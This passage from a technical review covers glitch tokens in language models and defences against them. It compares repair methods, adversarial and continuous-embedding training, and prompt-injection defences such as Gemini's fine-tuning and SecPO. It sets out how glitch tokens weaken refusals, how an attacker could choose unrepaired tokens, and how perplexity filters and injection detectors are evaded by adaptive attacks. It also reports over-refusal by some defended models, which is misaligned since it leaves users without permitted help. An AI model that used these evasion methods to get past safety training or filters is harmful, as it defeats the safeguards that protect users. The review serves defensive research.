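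The earlier comparison between GlitchCleaner and GlitchProber was weaker still. Fan and colleagues took GlitchProber's repair rates from its paper, which is why they give the average as 50.08 per cent rather than 50.06. Their figure of 2,968 tokens repaired by GlitchProber in Llama 2 7B is Zhang and colleagues' rate of 62.58 per cent applied to Fan and colleagues' own list of 4,743 tokens. The two methods were therefore tested on different tokens with different prompts. But GlitchCleaner also led by 46 points when Tang and colleagues ran both methods on the same lists, so its advantage doesn't depend on the earlier comparison.

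### Unsafe answers before and after repair

Tang and colleagues also tested the safety of *GlitchPatch*. They wrote 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, each containing a randomly chosen glitch token. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Repair | Mistral 7B | Qwen3.8-27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 22.1 | 17.3 | 23.4 |
| GlitchProber | 28.3 | 19.6 | 15.8 | 21.2 |
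| GlitchCleaner | 21.4 | 14.1 | 11.2 | 15.6 |
| GlitchEdit | 12.7 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 8.8 |
| GlitchPatch | 9.2 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 6.1 |

GlitchEdit prevented more unsafe answers than GlitchCleaner even though it fixed fewer tokens. Tang and colleagues say that GlitchEdit targets unsafe behaviour directly. GlitchCleaner's published training sets contain only repetition, spelling and length questions, so the model can't learn to refuse from them. A provider that cares mainly about safety shouldn't choose a repair by the share of tokens it fixes.

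The experiment has no control in which the models receive the same requests without a glitch token. Models sometimes answer harmful requests anyway, so it isn't clear how much of the 23.4 per cent rate the glitch tokens caused. The GlitchPatch results partly make up for this, because GlitchPatch changes a request's token IDs but not its text, so the fall of 17.3 points must come from the encoding. This is fairly good evidence that glitch tokens made the models less safe, but it doesn't establish what the rate would have been for plain requests.

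Some of the remaining unsafe answers probably come from tokens that GlitchPatch can't repair. It has a rule for 89.2 per cent of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B. If requests with the other tokens stayed unsafe at the original rate of 22.1 per cent, they would account for 2.4 of the remaining 4.9 percentage points.

The absolute rates are also uncertain because another language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, judged the answers. It agreed with two human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled answers, so its error rate may be as large as the 6.1 per cent it was measuring. The answers stopped after 64 tokens, which may hide later harmful content or make an answer look compliant when it was about to become a refusal. These problems affect every method, so the ranking is more reliable than the rates.

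The 23.4 per cent is also far below the pre-repair figure of 96.36 per cent that Tang and colleagues reported in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*. They describe the later experiment as following the earlier one and reproducing its findings, but it reproduces only the direction of the effect, not its size.

Repeated attempts could explain the gap in the starting rates. If a request counts as unsafe when any one of several tries succeeds, and each try succeeds 23.4 per cent of the time, 13 independent tries would succeed at least once in

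$$1 - (1 - 0.234)^{13} \approx 97 \text{ per cent}$$

of cases. But the same calculation would turn GlitchEdit's 8.8 per cent in the later experiment into about 70 per cent, whereas the earlier paper reports 2.87 per cent after repair. Counting repeated tries can't explain both figures.

A stronger attack is a more likely explanation. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* reports that simple ways of using glitch tokens got past the models' safety training. The *GlitchPatch* experiment put a random glitch token into each request, and a random token will usually be less effective than one an attacker has chosen because it works. The two papers' averages may also cover different models, but this alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, since none of the three models in the later experiment exceeded 31 per cent.

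Repairing a model protects only that model. Tang and colleagues found that the unsafe effects of glitch tokens, which carry over between models, also reach the moderation systems that screen text for harmful content. They reported the problem to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A provider that repairs its chat model may therefore need to repair its moderation model separately, using a new list of glitch tokens.

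Neither the safety experiment in *GlitchPatch* nor the abstract of *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* includes an attacker who knows about the repair. The *GlitchPatch* experiment used a random sample of tokens from the full list, without searching for those that still worked after the repair. For Qwen3.8-27B, GlitchPatch has no rule for about 3,200 of the 29,451 listed glitch tokens, and an attacker with a copy of the model could identify them.

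## Training on rare tokens and adversarial inputs

Further training could protect a model from rare tokens that nobody has listed, if it taught the model to handle unfamiliar tokens in general. Three methods might help. Rare-token augmentation adds training examples that contain rare tokens. Subword regularisation splits ordinary text into tokens in varied ways. Adversarial training searches for inputs that make the model fail and trains the model on them.

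### More exposure to rare tokens

The obvious remedy for an under-trained token is to train the model on more text that contains it. Li and colleagues recommend refining the training data as one way to reduce glitch tokens, but they did not test whether this works.

The extra text a developer can use depends on the token. For a medicine or a software package with a rare name, the developer can collect real sentences. For a merge fragment such as "rastructure" there are hardly any, so the developer would have to write artificial examples, such as requests to copy or spell the string. These can teach the model which letters the token contains, but they can't teach it a meaning because the string has none.

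Fan and colleagues came closest to testing this approach. They fine-tuned all the weights of five models on glitch tokens paired with correct answers, as a comparison for GlitchCleaner's gated adapter.

| Model | Glitch tokens | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4,743 | 23.05 | 21.54 | 46.38 | 42.34 |
| Gemma 2B | 29,831 | 10.99 | 2.67 | 38.14 | 33.62 |
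| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 2,539 | 34.57 | 25.54 | 53.45 | 53.38 |
| Qwen 7B | 27,686 | 47.84 | 40.33 | 54.27 | 54.14 |
| Yi 6B | 5,985 | 40.71 | 37.22 | 61.63 | 61.67 |
| Average | – | 31.43 | 25.46 | 50.77 | 49.03 |

Every model got worse at mathematics, but nearly all of the loss on MMLU came from Llama 2 and Gemma. The number of glitch tokens doesn't explain these losses, since Mistral had the fewest and lost the most points on GSM8K.

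Fan and colleagues measure the harm from full fine-tuning but don't report how many tokens it repaired. The harm may have little to do with rare tokens. A model trained only on short copying questions will probably forget some of what it knew, whichever strings it copies. Mixing the questions with ordinary text might prevent much of this forgetting.

Fan and colleagues also found 2,539 glitch tokens in Mistral 7B v0.1 but 1,020 in v0.3. They attribute the drop to larger and broader training data. That is plausible, but Mistral also enlarged the vocabulary and changed the instruction tuning between the two versions, and either change could affect how well a model repeats a string on request. Nobody outside Mistral can count how often the 2,539 tokens occurred in either version's training data.

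The match between embedding measures and token counts in OLMo is better evidence that exposure matters. Exposure can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 share a tokenizer and training data but have only about a third of their glitch tokens in common.

### Training on varied splits

Subword regularisation re-splits the training text at random, for example with BPE-dropout. This sometimes produces under-trained tokens, which is a drawback at run time but useful in training. If BPE-dropout skips each merge with a probability of 10 per cent, the toy tokenizer splits "than" into "tha" and "n" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8 per cent. It splits "that" into "tha" and "t" with the same probability, so the model now sees "tha" regularly.

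BPE-dropout could therefore train merge fragments without anyone listing them. It does not help with a username that is missing from the training text, because there is no occurrence to split.

Researchers have mostly studied whether this kind of training helps models read odd splits of ordinary words. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) used StochasTok, which repeatedly picks a token at random and replaces it with two shorter tokens that spell the same string. On word puzzles such as counting letters, a Llama model with a billion parameters, fine-tuned in the usual way, lost 29.8 per cent of its accuracy when they split the test questions at random. Fine-tuning with random splits removed most of that loss and did not lower accuracy on normally encoded questions.

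StochasTok produces some splits more often than others and some not at all. Steger and colleagues found that when an attacker chose the split, models trained with StochasTok did much worse than models trained on evenly sampled splits. Random splitting gave only mild protection when used in pre-training alone, although they had the resources to test this only on a model with 50 million parameters.

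They also tried putting worked examples in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. With ten examples, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 83.8 per cent on normally encoded puzzles and 72.3 per cent on heavily split ones. Splitting the examples too raised the score on split puzzles to 80.7 per cent. The gains on general question sets were small.

The loss in performance seems modest. In *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026), a model trained with BPE-dropout predicted text 1.40 per cent less well than an ordinary model at their usual vocabulary size. When the tokenizer was limited to 2,048 entries, the BPE-dropout model did better, needing 1.93 bits per byte of text against 2.37. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) warns that using BPE-dropout in only one stage of training can reduce performance.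 That study covered small-data models that analyse text rather than write it, which may be why Steger and colleagues saw no such loss when they introduced random splits at fine-tuning.

None of these experiments compared the number of glitch tokens before and after training. They also measured accuracy rather than refusals, so they did not test a 2023 suggestion by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning with BPE-dropout might teach a model to refuse harmful requests however they are split into tokens.

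### The adversarial training objective

Adversarial training began with image classifiers. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give the standard objective:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in T(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an input, $y$ for the right answer, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $T(x)$ for the set of changes that the attacker may make. The maximum is the inner search: with the weights fixed, a program looks for the allowed change that hurts the model most. The minimum is the outer update, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that input. The two steps alternate, so each search attacks the latest version of the model.

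For a chat model, $x$ is usually a harmful request, and the search looks for the change that makes a particular harmful answer $\hat y$ most likely. The update then minimises

$$-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) + \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta) - \log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u) .$$

The first term makes a refusal $y$ more likely, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third trains the model on an ordinary request $x_u$ and its answer $y_u$, because otherwise the model may learn to refuse everything.

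In 2023, Jain and colleagues tried a version of adversarial training that took less compute. Instead of searching for adversarial inputs during training, they mixed harmful prompts written by people into the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. Gibberish suffixes still succeeded 95 to 96 per cent of the time. When they also trained the model away from harmful answers, it repeated the same token in reply to almost any prompt.

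R2D2, by Mazeika and colleagues, was the first method to succeed with a real search for attacks during training, looking for gibberish suffixes token by token. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that one attack took 2,570 passes through the model and the whole training run took 166 million. They also found that the resulting model refused requests phrased as commands, including "Tell me a story", but accepted harmful requests phrased politely. It answered only 17 of 40 harmless requests written in the style of its training data.

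### Perturbing embeddings and hidden states

Xhonneux and colleagues made the search faster by changing embeddings instead of tokens. In continuous adversarial training (CAT), the input becomes $E(v_1)+\delta_1, \dots, E(v_n)+\delta_n$, where $E(v_i)$ is the embedding of the $i$-th token and no shift $\delta_i$ may be longer than a radius $\epsilon$. The shifted embeddings needn't match any real token, so the search can follow the gradient directly. Ten steps, or 20 passes through the model, are enough for each attack.

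On Mistral 7B, CAT cut the success rate of gibberish suffixes from 87.5 to 17.5 per cent, but it cut the success rate of attacks reworded by another language model only from 90 to 77.5 per cent. Results on other models were often better, although each rate comes from just 40 harmful requests. Some over-refusal remained. With its normal chat format, the CAT version of Zephyr 7B refused 217 of 5,700 MMLU questions, while the R2D2 model refused 308 and the original Zephyr refused none.

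Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's hidden states instead of the embeddings. *MixAT* (2025) compares both methods with a mixed method that rewords each harmful request and then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded request. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B as percentages, along with the paper's estimates of training cost. The harmless requests were chosen because they look harmful.

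| Training | Gibberish suffix succeeds | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 | – |
| CAT | 7.5 | 82.5 | 48.4 | $32 |
| LAT | 17.5 | 67.5 | 84.4 | $7 |
| MixAT | 22.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 | $8–22 |
| MixAT with some gibberish suffixes | 2.5 | 15.0 | 47.6 | $64 |

MixAT gives much broader protection than the other two methods, but the model refuses more than half of the harmless requests. Its score for conversation quality also fell from 73.3 to 55.6 out of 100. The paper's description of this trade-off as superior is hard to accept for a general assistant. Larger models had the same problem. The share of harmless requests that Qwen2.5 32B answered fell from 98.8 per cent to 47.2 per cent.

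Adding gibberish suffixes to one training example in ten cut the success rate of such suffixes from 22.5 to 2.5 per cent. Training against a particular kind of input evidently helps even a model already trained on perturbed embeddings. Training on attacks prepared in advance against the untrained model was much less useful, and the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25 to 52.5 per cent.

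### Gemini and later work on prompt injection

The most successful recent work deals with prompt injection, where the harmful instruction is in an email or web page that the model reads for its user. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind used adversarial fine-tuning in developing Gemini 2.5. They wrote varied conversations in which Gemini uses tools, and inserted thousands of injections that had worked in their automated attacks. They ran the same conversations with an added warning about private information, and trained Gemini on the answers that ignored the injection. They also used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need example answers.

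They then ran fresh attacks optimised against the new model. The table shows the success rates of the best injections, in per cent. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (readable text) | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor Critic (readable text) | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
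| Beam Search (random tokens) | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The success rate of fresh attacks fell by an average of 47 percentage points. The old attacks, which were optimised against Gemini 2.0, showed a larger fall, from 92 to 18 per cent on a set of 1,799 prompts. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the fresh attacks.

Random-token attacks almost entirely failed, which is the most encouraging result for rare tokens because such attacks could include them. But Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in many other ways, and there was no version of 2.5 without the adversarial fine-tuning for comparison. Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss of general ability, and the model matched other leading models on a public leaderboard of user preferences.

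*SecPO* (Chen, Peng et al., October 2026) reported the strongest results so far for an open method. For each of 19,157 training examples, one language model proposed eight injections a round for 30 rounds, and another scored how far each injection misled the model being trained. The researchers then updated the model on the highest-scoring of the 240 injections.

They also changed the loss. Earlier work used a standard method, DPO, which trains a model to prefer a good answer to a bad one, measured against the original model. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the log-probability of the good answer minus that of the bad one on input $x$, written $\Delta_\theta$ for the model in training and $\Delta_0$ for the original. If $x_{\text{inj}}$ is the input with an injection and $x_{\text{clean}}$ the same input without it, the new loss is

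$$\log\!\left(1 + e^{-\beta m}\right), \qquad m = \Delta_\theta(x_{\text{inj}}) - \Delta_0(x_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $\beta$ is 0.1. DPO subtracts $\Delta_0(x_{\text{inj}})$ instead, so it compares the new model with one that the injection has already fooled.

Suppose the original model gives the good answer a log-probability of −20 on the clean input and −60 on the injected one, and gives the bad answer −60 and −20. Halfway through training, the new model gives both answers −40 on the injected input. With DPO, $m$ is 0 − (−40) = 40 and the loss is 0.02, so training has almost stopped even though the model is as likely to obey the attacker as the user. With the new loss, $m$ is 0 − 40 = −40 and the loss is 4.02, so training continues.

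The table shows the percentage of test cases in which at least one of 800 attempts with a new type of attack succeeded. The average percentage score on six ordinary benchmarks is in brackets.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 (46.9) | 100 (88.9) |
| DPO, fixed attacks | 89.1 (47.3) | 93.7 (88.4) |
| DPO, searched attacks | 29.2 (47.1) | 60.9 (88.5) |
| New loss, searched attacks | 12.3 (47.5) | 13.3 (89.1) |

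Training Llama took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors, and calling the two outside models added to the cost. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen in 7 hours on eight processors, reusing the injections they had found against Llama. Training on stored attacks worked much better here than in *MixAT*, perhaps because the search had produced them against a model that was already learning to resist.

The defended Qwen model completed 71.7 per cent of the tasks in AgentDyn, the same as before the training. In this test, agents must change plans in response to what they read. Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0 per cent and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to needless refusals by Claude. Over-refusal is avoidable in this setting, where the right response to an attack is to carry on with the user's task.

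Their injections are readable English, however, and would seldom contain an under-trained token.

### Do perturbed embeddings cover rare tokens?

A rare token's embedding is a point in the same space as all the others. It is tempting to conclude that a model trained to withstand shifts in that space should also withstand rare tokens. For the argument to work directly, the rare embedding $e_g$ would have to lie within the radius $\epsilon$ of some ordinary embedding $e_v$ that the training perturbed. The distance between two vectors is at least the difference between their lengths:

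$$\lVert e_v - e_g \rVert \;\ge\; \big|\, \lVert e_v \rVert - \lVert e_g \rVert \,\big| .$$

In Qwen3.8-27B, the typical embedding length is 0.93 for ordinary tokens and 0.23 for untrained rows that no text can select, so a typical ordinary token is at least 0.70 away from a typical untrained row. Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius $\epsilon$ to between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average embedding length, although their appendix lists 0.3 for two models. For Qwen, a multiplier of 0.1 would give a radius of 0.09, and 0.3 would give 0.28. Both are far too small to reach the untrained row.

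Real glitch tokens have often had some training and may lie closer to other tokens, though Wu and colleagues note that many have unusually short embeddings or atypical positions. Even ordinary tokens tend to lie well apart. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distances between all 30,522 embeddings in a very small BERT model and found that the closest pair was 30 times further apart than the paper's perturbation radius. The paper used that radius for mathematical guarantees, and the radii used in training are larger.

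*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) points out another difference: swapping a token changes one position, while an embedding perturbation shifts every position at once. Moving 50 embeddings by 0.1 times the average embedding length each gives a total shift of √50 × 0.1, or about 0.7 average lengths. That is about as large as the shift from replacing one ordinary embedding in Qwen with an untrained one, but it is spread across all positions as slight noise rather than concentrated in one unfamiliar vector.

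Training in embedding space can still protect against inputs outside the radius. CAT considerably reduced the success of gibberish suffixes, which add new tokens instead of slightly changing existing ones. Across several versions of Gemma, Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between resistance to embedding attacks and resistance to suffixes. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In a simplified transformer, a larger training radius lowers the upper limit on the damage that attacks on the input can do.

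Embedding attacks with no limit on their size broke every model that Xhonneux and colleagues trained. Chen and colleagues tried an embedding search against prompt injection and did not find it effective. An attacker who can only type text has less freedom than an unlimited embedding attack, because the embeddings of rare tokens are fixed. Some protection against unsafe answers is therefore possible, but nobody seems to have measured it. CAT is unlikely to improve copying or spelling, because it teaches the model to answer "Sorry, I can't do that" and nothing about what a token contains.

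### Putting rare tokens into the search

A more direct approach is to change what the inner search may do. If $G$ is a list of rare tokens, the allowed changes could be

$$T_G(x) = \{\, x' : x' \text{ is } x \text{ with up to } k \text{ tokens from } G \text{ inserted} \,\} .$$

A token can be inserted at 51 places in a 50-token request. Using all 128,256 entries in Llama 3's vocabulary gives 6.5 million possible insertions. Using only the 556 tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B gives 28,356, few enough for a program to test a useful sample at each step. The program should skip any insertion if typing the resulting text would produce different tokens.

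Leaving the search to find rare tokens by chance would be very slow. If it draws $n$ tokens at random from a vocabulary of 128,000, the chance that a particular token turns up is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{128{,}000}\right)^{n} .$$

A string of 20 random tokens has about a 1 in 6,400 chance of containing a given token, so it would take about 4,400 such strings to have an even chance of including it. If each of Chen and colleagues' 19,157 examples contained 20 random tokens, a given token would appear three times on average, and one token in 20 would never appear. Inserting a single token from the list of 556 into each example instead would show the model every listed token about 34 times.

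The result is different under the broad definition of a glitch token, because Tang and colleagues count 22,026 in Llama 3.1 8B, or 17 per cent of the vocabulary. A random 20-token string therefore contains three or four on average. Training on random strings exposes the model to glitch tokens often, but rarely to any particular one.

Real searches use gradients to choose promising tokens, so they don't sample uniformly. This may not help much in finding under-trained tokens, because the gradient gives a good estimate only for embeddings near the current one, and under-trained embeddings are often far away.

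If every training example with a rare token ends in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse anything that contains one, including questions from people with rare names. The training data would also need harmless requests that contain the same tokens, paired with helpful answers.

### The missing experiment

There appears to be no controlled study of rare-token augmentation as a defence. Tang and colleagues list none in their survey of repairs and mention BPE-dropout only as a way to make models more tolerant of unusual splits. Fan and colleagues come closest with full fine-tuning, but they report no repair rate and have no control group.

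A proper test could start from Llama 3.1 8B, for which detailed lists of bad tokens already exist. The researchers would split the list at random, use one half in training and keep the other for testing. They would then train several copies of the model on the same amount of ordinary text, with different additions:

- nothing, to measure the effect of further training alone;
- copying, spelling and ordinary questions that contain the rare tokens;
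- the same questions with common tokens, to separate practice at the task from exposure to the token;
- the ordinary text re-split with BPE-dropout;
- harmful and harmless requests with rare tokens chosen by an inner search.

In another copy of the model, they could train only the input embeddings of the 556 listed tokens, which is about 2.3 million numbers. Because Llama 3.1 8B has separate input and output embedding tables, this would not change the results for inputs without those tokens.

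Varying the number of examples per token, from one to perhaps a thousand, would show how much exposure a token needs. The tests should use new prompt wording, measure the regression rate, and include general exams and harmless requests that look harmful. They should also present each harmful request with and without a rare token, a comparison missing from Tang and colleagues' safety experiment.

The results for the held-out tokens would be the most informative. If they improved about as much as the trained ones, the model would have learned something general about unfamiliar tokens, and an attacker could not get around the defence simply by choosing a token that wasn't on the list. If only the trained tokens improved, augmentation would be just another way to fix the tokens on the list, and it would take more work than re-encoding.

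## What an attacker who knows the defence can do

Blocklists, GlitchPatch and the internal repairs all start from a list of known glitch tokens. An attacker who knows this can look for whatever the list misses. A blocklist keeps such an attacker out only if four things are true:

1. The list contains every token that misbehaves.
2. The filter sees the same tokens as the model.
3. The list stays correct when the model changes.
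4. The attack needs rare tokens.

A careful provider can nearly meet the assumptions about which tokens the filter receives and how current the list is. The other two assumptions are much less likely to hold.

### Is the list complete?

Any list of glitch tokens depends on its definition of failure, and the published counts for Llama 3 differ by a factor of 40. Faster detectors also miss tokens that meet their own definition, and GlitchHunter, from Li and colleagues, missed over a third. Testing the whole vocabulary avoids these misses, but only for the skills tested. A token that a model can repeat, spell and count might still weaken its refusals, and no published list seems to be based on checking every token for this effect.

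Tokens that work well alone can also fail together. In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied unlikely pairs of tokens that each hold only part of a character. GlitchPatch provides indirect evidence that ordinary tokens can fail together too. Its replacements contain only normal tokens, but when Tang and colleagues removed the score for neighbouring tokens from its ranking, the fix rate on Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.5 to 81.7 per cent.

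Testing every pair of tokens is impractical. Qwen3.8-27B has 218,869 normal tokens, which make about 48 billion ordered pairs, 193,000 times the size of the vocabulary. If testing the vocabulary took an hour, testing the pairs would take 22 years. Many of these pairs never occur, because the tokenizer would merge them or split the text elsewhere, and most of the rest are presumably harmless.

A defender can regularly rescan the model with a search for bad behaviour instead of a known pattern in the embeddings. Wu and colleagues designed GlitchMiner to search this way because detectors that rely on such patterns may miss tokens that don't fit them. The defender can also limit pair testing to risky groups, such as incomplete characters. Rescanning makes an unlisted bad token harder for an attacker to find, but it can't show that none is left.

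### Does the filter see what the model sees?

Many filters are separate models with their own tokenizers, which may split an untrained token into ordinary pieces. Several popular prompt-injection detectors, for example, are fine-tuned versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018.

Even with the right tokenizer, a filter can check the text too early. Suppose an application checks two form fields separately and then joins them. With the toy vocabulary built from "than", "that" and "hat", a field containing "t" and a field containing "ha" both pass. Joined, they become "tha", the token that never appeared in the toy model's tokenized training text. Software that trims spaces or converts unusual characters after the check can cause the same problem.

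The solution is to check the final token IDs immediately before they enter the model. A provider can do this with a simple lookup, which makes the assumption very nearly true for text. A customer who can send only text has to reproduce the provider's processing and may not match it exactly.

No list of text tokens can screen images. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) covers attacks on web-browsing agents in which the malicious instruction is part of a pop-up's visible content.

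### Does the list stay correct?

Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B have the same vocabulary and similar sizes, but Tang and colleagues counted 31,040 glitch tokens in the older model and 29,451 in the newer one. At least 1,589 tokens therefore changed status. The real number is probably much higher, because tokens that became glitch tokens offset others that stopped being glitch tokens. Light fine-tuning should change fewer, though nobody seems to have measured this.

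An outdated list does harm in both directions. It blocks tokens that now work and lets through tokens that have stopped working.

Providers can fix this by rebuilding the list for every release. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* recommends including tokenization in adversarial testing, with regular audits and version control. A provider could store the list with an identifier for the exact weights and tokenizer, and block the server from starting if the identifier doesn't match the loaded model. Rebuilding the list takes little compute compared with training a model. A customer who rents a model may not know when it has changed, so they would have to rerun the tests on a schedule.

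### Does the attack need rare tokens?

Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, found that glitch tokens kept recurring in optimised attacks on Llama 2, but attacks also succeeded when the search could use only Chinese or only non-alphabetic tokens. Attacks in readable English can work too. Shi and colleagues' best readable injection succeeded in every calendar test on an undefended Gemini 2.0, and even a perfect list of glitch tokens would not have stopped it.

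Blocking one kind of attack is useful even when others remain possible. Re-encoding glitch tokens cut unsafe answers by 17 percentage points in the GlitchPatch safety experiment. The list removes a weakness that anyone can exploit by copying a published string, and it prevents accidents. These benefits support treating the list as maintenance, but not relying on it to stop a determined attacker.

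### Why an average fix rate is not a guarantee

GlitchPatch fixes 87.5 per cent of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, but 3,681 still fail. The percentage is a reasonable summary of how well it protects against accidents, since a user who stumbles on a glitch token will usually hit one that has been fixed. An attacker, however, can choose from the tokens that still fail and needs only one that is useful.

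If each of $n$ bad tokens has an independent chance $u$ of being useful for a particular attack, the chance that at least one is useful is

$$1-(1-u)^n .$$

The table compares the full list with the tokens left after the repair.

| Chance that a bad token is useful | At least one useful, before repair (29,451 tokens) | At least one useful, after repair (3,681 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | nearly 100% | 97.5% |
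| 1 in 10,000 | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 25.5% | 3.6% |

The repair removes seven eighths of the bad tokens in every row, but it only helps much if useful tokens are already very rare.

How many of the 3,681 tokens are useful depends on the attacker's aim, but many are probably useless. Tang and colleagues' fix rates under narrower definitions imply that about 500 of them originally failed only the length test, and a token that makes a model miscount letters is of little use to an attacker. Another 1,473, mostly single bytes and other short units, have no alternative encoding, and some of those may never occur in ordinary text. Land and Bartolo found that the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral tokenizers contain byte tokens for plain English characters that already have their own tokens, so no text can produce the byte versions.

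That still leaves many tokens. The model originally couldn't repeat about 2,540 of the 3,681. Many of these would probably work for an attacker who only wants to corrupt a name or break a piece of code. In Tang and colleagues' samples from five unrepaired models, 71 per cent of glitch tokens caused a failure in at least one of three realistic tasks: answering a question about a name, copying a sentence or completing code.

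Getting a harmful answer is harder, but the published average may understate the risk. After the repair, Qwen3.8-27B gave unsafe answers to 4.9 per cent of harmful requests containing a random glitch token. An attacker could instead use only the 3,200 or so tokens without a GlitchPatch rule. If these are as effective as the average glitch token, the attacker would succeed 22.1 per cent of the time, the rate before the repair. In ten independent tries, the attacker would then succeed at least once 92 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent at the published rate. This assumption may be too pessimistic, since short byte tokens could well be less effective than usernames and code fragments. Tang and colleagues could settle the question by reporting the unsafe rate separately for tokens without a rule.

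### Early tests of perplexity filters

Jain and colleagues tested their perplexity filters in 2023 against an attacker who knew about them. The attacker's search rewarded strings for being probable as well as for getting a harmful answer. The resulting strings nearly always got past the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20 per cent got past the ten-token window filter. When the attacker required even more natural text, the attack worked no better than making the harmful request without an added string.

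Shortening the string helped the attacker more. Strings of 20 tokens worked 32 per cent of the time and passed the window filter 17 per cent of the time, while strings of 10 tokens worked 52 per cent of the time and passed 32 per cent of the time. If working and passing were independent, the shorter strings would have done both about 17 per cent of the time, three times as often as the longer ones.

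Jain and colleagues concluded that the filter held up against the search methods of the time. Their attacker was limited to 513,000 model evaluations, and they argued that a defence is worth having if it makes attacks require much more computation. That was reasonable in 2023, but they assumed that attackers would keep searching for gibberish.

### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

Shi and colleagues tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0, using injections designed to steal a passport number through a calendar tool. They prepared one set of attacks against the undefended model and another with each defence in place. The table shows the success rate of the best attack in each set, in per cent.

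| Defence | What it does | Attacks prepared without it | Attacks prepared against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Shows the model sample injections in advance | 67.6 | 98.4 |
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text throughout | 75.2 | 82.4 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the untrusted text | 77.4 | 95.2 |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the untrusted text, not to reveal private data | 5.8 | 10.8 |
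| Perplexity filter | Blocks improbable text | 99.8 | 75.0 |
| Self-reflection | Asks the same model whether an attack took place | 44.2 | 66.2 |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Another model compares the untrusted text with the response | 68.2 | 14.8 |
| User-instruction classifier | Another model compares the user's request with the response | 0.4 | 3.0 |

Attacks designed to get past the perplexity filter or the retrieved-data classifier succeeded less often than attacks that weren't. Shi and colleagues suspect that these defences gave the attacker's search a poor signal without making the model any safer. An attacker can use whichever attack works better, so the higher success rate in each row is the better measure of the defence. For the retrieved-data classifier, that rate is 68.2 per cent rather than 14.8.

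The user-instruction classifier did best, probably because it never reads the attacker's text. It checks only whether the response fits the user's request. The same approach should work against glitch tokens, since forwarding a passport number is just as suspicious whatever tokens caused it. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning and the classifiers may be overfitted to a simple test in which the attacker needs only one extra action. The warning would also hinder users who want to share private information.

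### Stronger attackers, 2025 and 2026

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on 12 published defences, using automated searches and a contest with over 500 human participants. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Stock attacks succeeded against Spotlighting as little as 1 per cent of the time, while the new attacks succeeded over 95 per cent of the time. The new attacks on StruQ, the defence with reserved delimiters, succeeded in every case tested.

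Three of the four detectors in the study let through over 90 per cent of the attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71 per cent. The automated attacker could see each detector's confidence score, which a real service would normally hide. But the human participants also beat every detector, and on a shared subset of tests they succeeded every time, while the automated attacker succeeded 69 per cent of the time. Many of the successful messages looked like ordinary office notes, so a stricter detector would have blocked real ones as well.

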